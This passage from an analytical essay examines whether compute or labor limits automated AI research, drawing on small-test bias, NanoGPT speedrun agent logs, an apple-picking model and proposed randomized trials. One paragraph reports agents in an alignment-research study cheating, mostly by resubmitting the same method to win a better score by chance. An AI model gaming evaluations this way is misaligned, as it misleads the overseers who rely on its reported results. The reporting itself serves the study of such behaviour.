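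The transformer is a less worrying case. It beat the LSTM by a wide margin even in very small runs, so small tests would have picked the right design while understating its advantage. Small tests are most misleading for an idea that starts out behind. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ calculations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It breaks even at 10¹⁹ calculations and needs only 1/32 as much compute at 10²⁴. A team that tests it only at 10¹⁸ will drop it. Gundlach and colleagues think such algorithms may exist, but it is hard to know how many, since researchers would rarely have tested them at a scale large enough to show their advantage.

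The effect on a laboratory's choices can be large. Suppose one in ten new architectures is good and a full test takes 25 units of compute. Fully testing every architecture takes 250 units per success on average. The laboratory then adds a small initial test that takes 0.25 units and passes 20 percent of bad architectures. The table shows what happens as the small test passes fewer of the good ones.

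| Good architectures that pass the small test | Compute per success | Good architectures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 units | 20% |
| 30% | 183 units | 70% |
| 20% | 263 units | 80% |
| 10% | 500 units | 90% |

With an 80 percent pass rate, the small test cuts the compute needed for research on architectures to a third of what it would be without the test. With a 10 percent pass rate, which could happen if most good architectures start out behind, the research needs twice as much compute as it would without the test. New architectures would then look like a poor use of compute in the laboratory's records, even though the small test caused the poor results. Automated researchers who learn from these records would probably learn the same bias.

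Testing at several sizes can reduce the problem. Runs at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent of full size, with and without the change, would take less than 3 percent of the compute of one full run. They might show that a new design is catching up as scale increases, even while it is still behind. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference between LSTMs and transformers with experiments that took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. But they already knew which comparison to make and had learning rates tuned for both designs. Good settings for a new architecture are usually unknown, so a team may have to tune them at each size, or have a theory for transferring them between sizes, before it can trust the trend.

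Fitting trends across small models is a promising use for abundant labor. Automated researchers could tune each model carefully, look for bugs and check whether the trend depends on one unusual run. For comparing datasets, which differ only modestly, fitting trends gave no advantage over testing at a single model size. It may work better for architectures whose efficiency improves with scale at clearly different rates.

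### Whether growing compute shaped what researchers found

The past importance of scale-dependent improvements doesn't prove that future progress needs growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues write in an appendix that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers would gain nothing from algorithms that help only with far more compute than anyone has, and they couldn't verify that those algorithms work. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

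The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme dependence on scale with the formula

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

where A is again the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until compute grows. If researchers can instead redirect their work toward improvements that suit the compute they have, progress may continue.

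There is little historical evidence on how well this would work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ calculations. But many researchers were aiming at larger models, so they might have made more progress if small runs had been the goal.

Redirecting research in this way would mean giving up on ideas that need large tests. Whether this is a mistake depends on the scale at which those ideas start to help. A laboratory with fixed compute loses nothing by ignoring an architecture that would help only at a hundred times the size of its largest run, but it does lose if it rejects one that looks poor in a small test and would help at the size of its current largest run.

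### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

If small runs can't reveal which ideas work at scale, the number of near-frontier experiments may limit progress. Davidson disputes this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments had been a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress would have slowed.

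The available growth rates support the claim that the number of largest-size training runs the world's chips could handle fell. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held for a decade, the number of runs would fall by a factor of 7 to 64. However, the chip figure comes from a 2026 estimate and may not describe the whole decade.

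The worldwide number of near-frontier experiments may also be the wrong measure, because companies keep many of their results secret and each depends largely on its own experiments. If the leading companies own a growing share of the world's chips, each could run as many near-frontier experiments as before while the worldwide number falls. Public data can't show whether this is happening, and Whitfill and Wu assume in their regression that the number per company stayed constant.

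Whether progress stayed equally fast is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends on the model used for comparison. They consider a series of transformers that use more compute each year but share the same design, which includes a component that doubles their efficiency. These models seem to become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't improve after the initial doubling when compared with standard transformers. Rapid measured progress after 2017 could therefore partly reflect growing compute, even if researchers were finding fewer new improvements.

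Davidson's conclusion also requires near-frontier experiments to have been the scarce input ten years ago. Labor may have been the main constraint then, with experiments becoming the constraint only recently. A contractor with ten excavators and two drivers can sell five excavators without getting less done, then get more done by hiring drivers until every remaining excavator has one. Similarly, AI companies hired many more researchers while the number of near-frontier experiments they could run fell. The past decade is strong evidence against the view that progress always rises and falls in proportion to near-frontier experiments, but weak evidence about what happens when automated researchers make labor abundant.

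Gundlach and colleagues identify two scale-dependent improvements, which give mixed evidence on whether finding such improvements requires plentiful near-frontier experiments. The transformer, by far the larger improvement, dates from 2017, when near-frontier experiments used much less compute and were, by Davidson's account, more plentiful. The better balance of model size and data came in 2022, when such experiments were scarcer. Hoffmann and colleagues found it by training models smaller than the largest of the time, then trained Chinchilla to confirm it.

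## Observing what automated researchers do with their budgets

People found both of these improvements, and automated researchers may choose their tests differently. Some automated researchers have already run thousands of experiments, and their developers have published logs of what the systems tried and the resources they used. A detailed enough log shows whether the abundant labor went into reducing the compute that large tests need or into running more small tests.

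### Reading a research log

The share of the budget spent on the agents' inference is usually the easiest figure to find. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that improve language models after their initial training. In a four-day campaign, the chips for experiments cost $10,800 and the agents' inference cost about $1,100, or 9 percent of the total. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for results, while chips were idle for lack of an agent less than 1 percent of the time. Extra agents would have had no free chips to use, so they could have helped only by choosing better experiments.

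Agents with round-the-clock access to chips have little reason to use them sparingly, so the 9 percent doesn't mean that thinking is a poor replacement for tests.

The size of the runs bears more directly on the question. *Athanor*'s 500 jobs averaged about 6 chip-hours each. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on model architectures for about ten weeks and submitted roughly 150 jobs, which averaged 16 chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 400 trillion calculations per second per chip, or around four million times as many as the average architecture job. Small jobs suggest bias only if the agent's budget allowed larger ones, so an agent's tests should be compared with the largest test it had the budget to run.

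Someone also has to judge how novel the ideas were, because novelty can't be inferred from the size of the test an idea needs.

Finally, a log may show whether gains continued as labor was added. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to lower the error of a small language model by changing its training program. Three teams of agents, working on architecture, training schedule and optimizer, reached a certain error in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In a second comparison, the teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings already close to their best values and never proposed the teams' first improvement, a change to the order of a normalization step. Organizing the agents into teams roughly halved the number of experiments needed in the first comparison, though the teams may also have used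 more inference compute.

### 77 records in the NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with an unusually long history of human work to compare with that of automated researchers. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

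METR classified all 77 records in 2026 by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. Shallow and moderately deep ideas together account for a 21-fold speedup, and the deepest ideas account for only about 1.5-fold.

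The contest's scoring undervalues some deep ideas. Muon, the method for updating weights, came out of the contest and cut training time by 21 percent, while a bundle of known techniques gave a 32 percent speedup. But developers of far larger models, such as Kimi K2, have since adopted Muon, and the contest's scores don't reflect that.

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants seem to have used up much of what they could borrow and then had to invent more themselves.

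The contest's official history lists four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. Hiverge sped up communication between chips and changed how the model's layers connect. Locus combined two calculations into one, Aster improved memory access, and Station changed the learning rate and the lengths of text used in training. Station also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

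METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents are less original than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20 percent of the time. The history also leaves out how many ideas the agents tried, how much compute they used and how much their human partners guided them.

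### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents might make real improvements and then stop. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than a person for the same money but can only reach the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

g × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − g) × e^(−r_H x_H)

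where g is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the possible improvements and find about 10 percent of the remaining reachable ones per $1,000. People can reach all of them but find only about 1 percent of those remaining per $1,000. After $10,000, agents alone would have found 19 percent of all improvements, and people alone about 10 percent. People would catch up at around $34,500, when both would have found 29 percent. Another $34,500 would add less than 1 percentage point if spent on agents, but 21 points if spent on people. The best plan is to spend the first $13,500 on agents and the rest on people.

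In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents and then stalls. Agents also achieve less when other agents have already worked on the same code. Cunningham and Shetty give two rough figures, about a week and about a month of professional work, for what agents could contribute to a well-studied problem as of March 2026.

This model counts an improvement as "easy" if an agent can find it, and leaves out experiment compute. But Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, partly because testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute. An agent without enough compute for these tests would stall just as if it had run out of ideas, and its progress curve wouldn't show the reason.

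It would count against the model if an agent kept its lead over people at large budgets, if a second run of the same agent added as much as the first, or if each doubling of spending added the same gain. In the example, doubling the spending on agents from $50,000 to $100,000 adds only 0.2 percentage points. Comparing generations of agents is a much weaker test, because a longer reach can explain any new gain.

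### Spending $10,000 on an agent

In July 2026, METR published a test that compares agents with people at equal cost. It measures an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people with the same money. In the apple-picking example, the horizon is about $34,500. The budget should include the cost of experiments, because otherwise an agent that uses a great deal of compute could look cheap.

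To estimate how much human labor went into the records, METR interviewed two of the contest's most productive contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 percent to match the interviews. From both sources, METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It estimated the total human effort at roughly 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. These figures are very uncertain and leave out the research behind ideas that contestants borrowed.

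METR started the agents from the 78th record, at 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. Each agent had 32 H100 chips. METR tested six models, from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It also reran the agents' claimed improvements to filter out lucky results.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that passed this check. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, at most about 1.3 percent of the estimated human effort. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's would be worth adopting.

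METR recalculated the horizons of these two models with lower and higher estimates of the human cost. At its horizon, an agent has achieved the same speedup that people would achieve for the same money, so the original and recalculated horizons also give three points on each agent's progress curve.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speedup there |
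|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.76 percentage points between $160 and $2,300, but only 0.02 points between $2,300 and $9,400. Opus 4.8 also slowed sharply, although its last horizon lies beyond the $10,000 budget and presumably assumes no further progress. The apple-picking model predicts such a stall, and predicts it especially early here because agents had already contributed to the starting code. But METR describes a single run per model, so the stall could partly be bad luck.

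The agents used far more compute relative to labor than people did. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of the agents' runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. That is about $280 per record, compared with around $3,600 of labor per record if the six records in the interviews are typical. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR gave the agents continuous access to the chips and thinks they ran many experiments inefficiently, so their heavier use of compute may not show that experiments become the main cost once labor is cheap.

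The agents used their abundant reasoning mostly to make small adjustments. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, largely combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favorite of their ideas was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timing of steps in the logs of training runs it had already done.

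### Longer runs and newer models

METR's test leaves out every model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but some of those newer models have entered a related contest. Entrants try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimizer, schedules, starting weights and some other settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 work on this for two weeks in May. They did about 10,000 runs averaging 1.4 chip-hours each, and Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human best of 2,990.

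By August, the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models that started from a program needing 3,290 steps. The agents had no internet access this time, partly because earlier agents may have paid too much attention to other contestants' published changes. The table splits four models' best results into the steps saved in the first 24 hours and those saved later.

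| Model | Saved in first 24 hours | Saved later | Length in days | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 6.1 | 36% |

All four models made substantial progress after the first day, though Fable 5 slowed somewhat, taking more than a week to save as many steps again as it had saved on the first day. These runs don't give an expenditure horizon because there is no estimate of what people spent to reach 2,600 steps. They suggest that METR's low four-figure results are out of date for the strongest models, though Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are missing from this comparison too.

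According to Prime Intellect, the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method. Stronger models therefore got much more out of the same kind of small test, but their ideas were still similar to those in the literature.

The software around a model also affects how it experiments. *Prime Agent* (2026) counts how many experiments agents created outside the contest's training script, for example to check a hunch before a full run. DeepSeek V4 Pro created about six times as many per training run with the Prime Agent software as with Claude Code. When Kimi K3 used Prime Agent, it wrote a tool that ran about 90 screening experiments, but it built nothing similar with its own developer's software. In Prime Intellect's results, Kimi K3 closed 52 percent of the gap with Prime Agent and 46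 percent without it. A log can therefore reflect the agent's software as well as the model's judgment.

### Alignment research with half-hour tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied research in which tests also take little compute. Their automated researchers, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct unwanted behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small language models. Five of them worked on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours. Each method got the same test, about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

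An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, so the price of compute, measured in hours of labor, was nearly 40 times higher for the automated researchers. The automated researchers produced 1,601 methods, which needed about 800 chip-hours of training at half an hour each.

The automated researchers' scores improved on all ten problems. On the seven problems where human researchers also submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after a test, so the comparison mainly shows the value of many quick attempts. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging for small tests, although that is a modest increase in scale.

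The automated researchers kept returning to familiar ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used a standard technique that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Differences in testing time can't explain this, because every method got the same half hour. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the influence of the published literature.

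Inability doesn't seem to explain it either, since the automated researchers could come up with more original ideas than they normally tested, at least by an AI judge's standards. In two further runs, they could test a method only if the judge considered it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. These methods did at least as well on the target benchmarks as before. In a separate audit based on simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

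Because tests took little compute, some agents also relied on chance to improve their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by luck.

The study provides little evidence about ideas that need long tests, because none could be run. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Studying these would take many long runs, so they expect slower progress on them. They had already limited an agent's options to make testing easier. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a far larger model, they let it create training data but ruled out new training methods, so that each attempt would be fast and use little compute. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment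 score of 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent.

### Open-ended questions and unspent budgets

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and had Opus 4.8 agents spend six days on each. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had $3,000 for inference, a separate budget for chips, and no fixed benchmark to improve. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

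The two agents handled the engineering without trouble, including running hundreds of chip-hours of experiments. They began with ambitious hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked examples and abandoned them as soon as the results were disappointing. Both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It later ran larger experiments, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but mainly to confirm a negative finding.

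A shortage of compute does not explain these choices well. Both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues report that neither fully used its computing resources. The agents could check their budgets at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

More thinking didn't correct the problem. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't design stronger tests or change which experiments they ran.

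Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in a different way. It spent its $3,000 inference budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. The agent ran out of inference budget with nearly 100 hours left, so its small tests are not evidence that experiment compute was scarce.

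Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to generalize from, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the organizers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Even so, the unspent budget is a fairly objective sign that something other than money kept the tests small. The study's participants disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions.

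### Three causes of a preference for cheap tests

Agents may favor small tests because compute is scarce, because they lack the ability to plan and interpret larger ones, or because the benchmark allows only small ones. If scarcity is the cause, agents should choose larger tests when they get more compute. If limited ability is the cause, they will leave the extra compute unused or waste it, and a better model should choose better tests with the same budget. If the benchmark is the cause, every agent will run small tests, and researchers can't tell from the logs what the agents would have chosen elsewhere.

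| Log | Could agents choose much larger tests? | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| METR, speed contest | No | Gains stalled before the money ran out, which points to limited ability more than scarce compute |
| Prime Intellect, fewest steps | No | Models differed widely on the same task, so ability matters |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Test costs did not cause the preference for familiar methods |
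| Kirgis and colleagues | Yes | Agents ran small tests with money left, which points to limited ability |

The agents in the first three logs prefer familiar or shallow ideas, which is easily confused with preferring tests that use little compute. In the speed contest, a full test takes less than two minutes whether the idea is a new kind of attention mechanism or a slightly different learning rate. The two ideas differ mostly in the labor needed to come up with them. METR's AI judge estimated that an original improvement takes people about eight times as much work as a borrowed one for the same speedup. An agent that keeps adjusting settings may be avoiding hard thinking, even when the harder idea would need no more compute.

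The causes can also overlap. Developers may train agents mostly on tasks with quick, automatic scores because those cost the least to provide. An agent trained this way could become good at cheap tests but stay poor at planning expensive ones. Its behavior would then seem to come from limited ability, even though the price of compute had shaped its training.

People who study agents face the same compute prices. METR chose the NanoGPT contest partly because progress there is cheap to verify, and notes that testing a change to a frontier model's pre-training can take millions of dollars of compute. Public logs therefore come mostly from work that doesn't need large tests or can't run them. Conditions are different inside leading companies, where chips are scarce but near-frontier experiments are possible. Anthropic's published ratings cover AI's share of the company's research work, but not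 the size of the tests its agents choose.

Only METR reports what happened when agents got more compute. Each agent had eight chips in earlier versions of its test and later had 32. METR's informal impression is that the agents' experiments became slightly more ambitious after the increase, as one would expect if a shortage of compute had limited them. But METR also changed the software so that agents could run experiments in parallel without waiting for each one to finish, and that change alone might explain the difference.

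## Designing a trial that varies labor and compute

A trial could isolate the effect of more compute by giving otherwise identical teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute, assigned at random.

### Three proposed designs

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also want to test whether algorithms found in small runs still work in large ones, but they acknowledge that few organizations have enough compute to check this at the frontier.

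Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomize both labor and compute, though they describe this as expensive. A less expensive version would use AI labor in place of people. The cheapest option is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The first two designs differ greatly in cost, based on figures from the study by Jaffe and Sherburn. Their human experts worked a median of 67 hours per task and earned an average of $119 an hour. A hundred times as much labor would cost about $800,000 for one team on one small task. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 paid for the chip, so a hundred times as much AI labor would cost roughly $20,000.

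Even a rich laboratory would struggle to find 100 times as many skilled people for a randomly chosen team, so a trial with human labor could probably do little more than double the team's labor. Using AI labor removes that limit, but the results would apply to the agents available at the time. The survey costs almost nothing, but managers would have to guess about budgets they have never had.

### How large the change has to be

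The table shows how much research effort grows when labor rises and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs. The last two columns show roughly how many teams a trial needs at each budget for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing two values of σ. They assume that the results of equally equipped teams typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Teams per budget to tell 0.5 from 1 | To tell 1 from 2 |
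|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1,130 | 4,390 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 | 13 | 40 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 4 |

A trial that doubles labor would need thousands of teams, but a handful could be enough for one that raises it 100-fold. The smallest numbers are too low, because a trial with so few teams can't reliably measure how much teams vary. If duplicated work makes progress rise only with the square root of research effort, every number in the last two columns quadruples.

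Doubling labor also makes it hard to separate σ from the weights. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.6, doubling labor raises research effort 1.32-fold, almost the same as with equal weights and a σ of 0.5. A 100-fold increase in labor makes the two cases easy to tell apart, because research effort rises 6.3-fold in the first and 1.98-fold in the second.

A trial could instead cut compute to a hundredth and keep labor fixed. The ratio of labor to compute changes just as much, and research effort falls to 2, 10 or 30 percent of its starting level at the three values of σ. This costs less than adding labor, but a team with so little compute can't run a large test, so the trial would show little about ideas that need one.

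### Asking people instead

The answers to the manager survey, each expressed as a multiple of current progress, show whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes. They are complements if the product of the answers to A and B is smaller than the answer to C, and substitutes if it is larger. This holds for any weights.

Rounding a manager's answers can greatly change the estimate of σ. Suppose a manager values researchers and compute equally and expects doubling both to make progress twice as fast. If the manager expects 41 percent more progress from either doubling alone, σ is 1, but rounding that answer up to 50 percent makes σ infinite. A survey that asked about 100 times the labor would be less sensitive to rounding, but it would ask managers about conditions further from anything they have seen.

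Earlier surveys asked about one input at a time. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of AI experts, 51.2 percent of participants expected unlimited compute to at least double the rate of progress, which with equal weights implies a σ of 0.5 or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of an input. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that less researcher effort would have been among the least important changes. But the two questions weren't equivalent, because "half" the fall in computing costs meant half on a logarithmic scale. A 100-fold fall would have become a 10-fold fall, leaving compute ten times as expensive. Many respondents also answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that they misunderstood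 the question.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports guesses from five researchers from leading AI companies about a much larger change. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900, while compute keeps growing as usual. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. With equal weights on labor and compute, that range puts σ between 0.5 and about 0.93 if progress is proportional to research effort, but between about 0.7 and well above 2 if progress rises with the square root of effort.

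The researchers also expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because writing the code is most of the cost of a small experiment and teams remove most bugs before a large run. However, their expectations are weak evidence, because the interviewers spoke to only five people and recruited them through their own contacts.

### Trials that have changed only labor

No one appears to have published a trial that assigns both inputs at random. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to the version with AI labor when they limited Opus 5.0 to 40 chip-hours and varied how much it reasoned. Its compute multiplier, which is 1 for the best human expert, was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest standard setting. The intervals around these values overlap a lot, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. In one comparison in *AutoScientists*, the teams had the same experiment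 compute as the single agent but used more tokens, though less than about ten times as many.

These comparisons are evidence that extra thinking can save compute. But neither included a group with more compute, so they can't show whether compute becomes more useful as labor grows, which is the main difference between complements and substitutes. Their tests were also too small to show what happens to ideas that need a lot of compute to test.

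### Following each idea

Total progress can't reveal a bias toward cheap tests, so a trial also has to follow individual ideas, including those that teams never test.

Agents would log every idea before testing it. A separate panel, which doesn't know the team's budget, would estimate how much compute a standard test of the idea needs. The log would then record how much compute the team used, or that it dropped the idea. If the standard test needs 100 chip-hours and the team answers the question with 25, labor has cut the compute by a factor of four. Comparing these factors across ideas would show whether labor saves a larger share of the compute when the standard test needs more of it. The bias can weaken when labor is nearly free only if this is true.

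The organizers would also test a random sample of the dropped ideas at full size, with their own compute, to find out whether the team was right to drop them.

Finally, the organizers would retest each team's adopted changes on a larger model, since a team can appear to use compute efficiently by collecting improvements that disappear in larger models. The organizers should do the reruns themselves, because Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between starting points in their first experiment, and ignored gains smaller than that variation.

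### A trial with four budgets

In one possible trial, teams of AI agents improve the training recipe for a model with 1 billion parameters. A full-size run on 20 billion tokens takes about 80 chip-hours, and a small test on a model with 150 million parameters takes about 2. The smaller compute budget, about 1,000 chip-hours, is enough for 12 full-size runs or 500 small tests. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour.

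| Group | AI labor | Experiment compute | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $200 | 1,000 chip-hours | $2,200 |
| More labor | $20,000 | 1,000 chip-hours | $22,000 |
| More compute | $200 | 10,000 chip-hours | $20,200 |
| More of both | $20,000 | 10,000 chip-hours | $40,000 |

Each group has eight teams, and every team works on the same four tasks so that differences between tasks don't distort the comparison. The 128 runs cost about $2.7 million. Retesting all the final recipes on a model with 4 billion parameters and four times the data adds about $340,000, since each retest takes 16 times the compute of a full-size run. If people did the work instead of agents, labor for the two groups that get 100 times as much labor would cost about $51 million.

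All teams start from the same code and have two weeks per task. They can divide their labor among as many agents as they like, because the value of a 100-fold increase in tokens depends on how the tokens are used. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that beyond a certain point, extra tokens help more in new independent sessions than in longer ones. The log must also record how much labor each team actually used. In one long run in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), 98 percent of the last 1,500 sessions didn't use any tools, so they can't have run any experiments.

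METR (2026) set out useful criteria for choosing a problem. Progress should come in regular steps. Agents should not have trained on the problem or know later solutions, and they should not start from code that other agents have already optimized. These conditions conflict because older starting points are more likely to be in a model's training data and newer ones more likely to include agents' work. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the conflict by writing new tasks, spending about 30 hours on each, and keeping them private.

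The tasks must also include ideas that take a lot of compute to test. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and it judged none to be a new invention. The human experts' submissions included no inventions either, so the small budget or the type of task may have been part of the reason. The organizers could therefore give every team a list of 40 possible changes, including ten that look useless in small tests but help at full size. It is easier to find collections of training text that fit this description than new architectures, because Magnusson and colleagues have already compared many collections at both model sizes.

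### Reading the results

The first comparison is how much a tenfold increase in compute helps when labor is scarce versus when it is abundant. The table gives the expected gains in research effort with equal weights.

| σ | 100 times the labor | 10 times the compute, base labor | 10 times the compute, 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
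| 2 | 30-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.4-fold |

The last column is the further gain from adding compute to a team that already has 100 times the labor. Extra compute helps more when labor is abundant if the two are complements, and less if they are substitutes. This holds for any weights, even if duplicated work makes progress rise more slowly than research effort.

Next come the ideas. The table compares the group with more labor to the base group, with compute the same in both.

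| What the organizers measure | Thinking frees compute for costly ideas | Teams rightly retreat to cheap ideas | Teams become biased toward cheap tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on costly ideas | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Progress per chip-hour from dropped costly ideas | No higher than from the tweaks tested | Lower than from the tweaks tested | Higher than from the tweaks tested |

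For example, suppose base teams use 300 of their 1,000 chip-hours on three compute-heavy ideas, while teams with more labor use 500 chip-hours on 20 such ideas, at 25 each. That would be strong evidence for the first effect, provided those teams' conclusions hold at full size. Suppose instead that the teams with more labor use 950 chip-hours on tweaks, and the organizers find that the compute-heavy ideas they dropped would have brought twice as much progress per chip-hour. Then the second effect was stronger, and it biased the teams toward tweaks.

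The group with more labor and more compute helps to explain a retreat from costly ideas to small tests. If its teams go back to costly ideas, scarce compute probably caused the retreat. If they run even more small tests or leave the chips idle, they probably lack the ability to plan large tests.

### Ways the trial could mislead

Teams may need time to find methods that suit abundant labor. An agent that receives 100 times its usual budget might repeat its usual work 100 times, which would make σ look low. Letting teams keep their notes and software from one task to the next would help them find better methods. If the order of tasks varies between teams and the benefit of extra labor still grows from the first task to the fourth, the early results understate what labor can do. A deadline can also make compute look less valuable than it is. When *AutoScientists* ran on four chips instead of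 one, the time per experiment fell only 2.18-fold, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before.

The largest tests in this trial are much smaller than near-frontier experiments, which are too expensive to include. At $2 per chip-hour, a single training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $140 million. Even if labor replaces 80-hour runs well, it may not replace runs a million times larger, where laboratories have fewer records and theories are more likely to fail. A large laboratory could partly address this by randomizing the budgets of teams that already work on its models.

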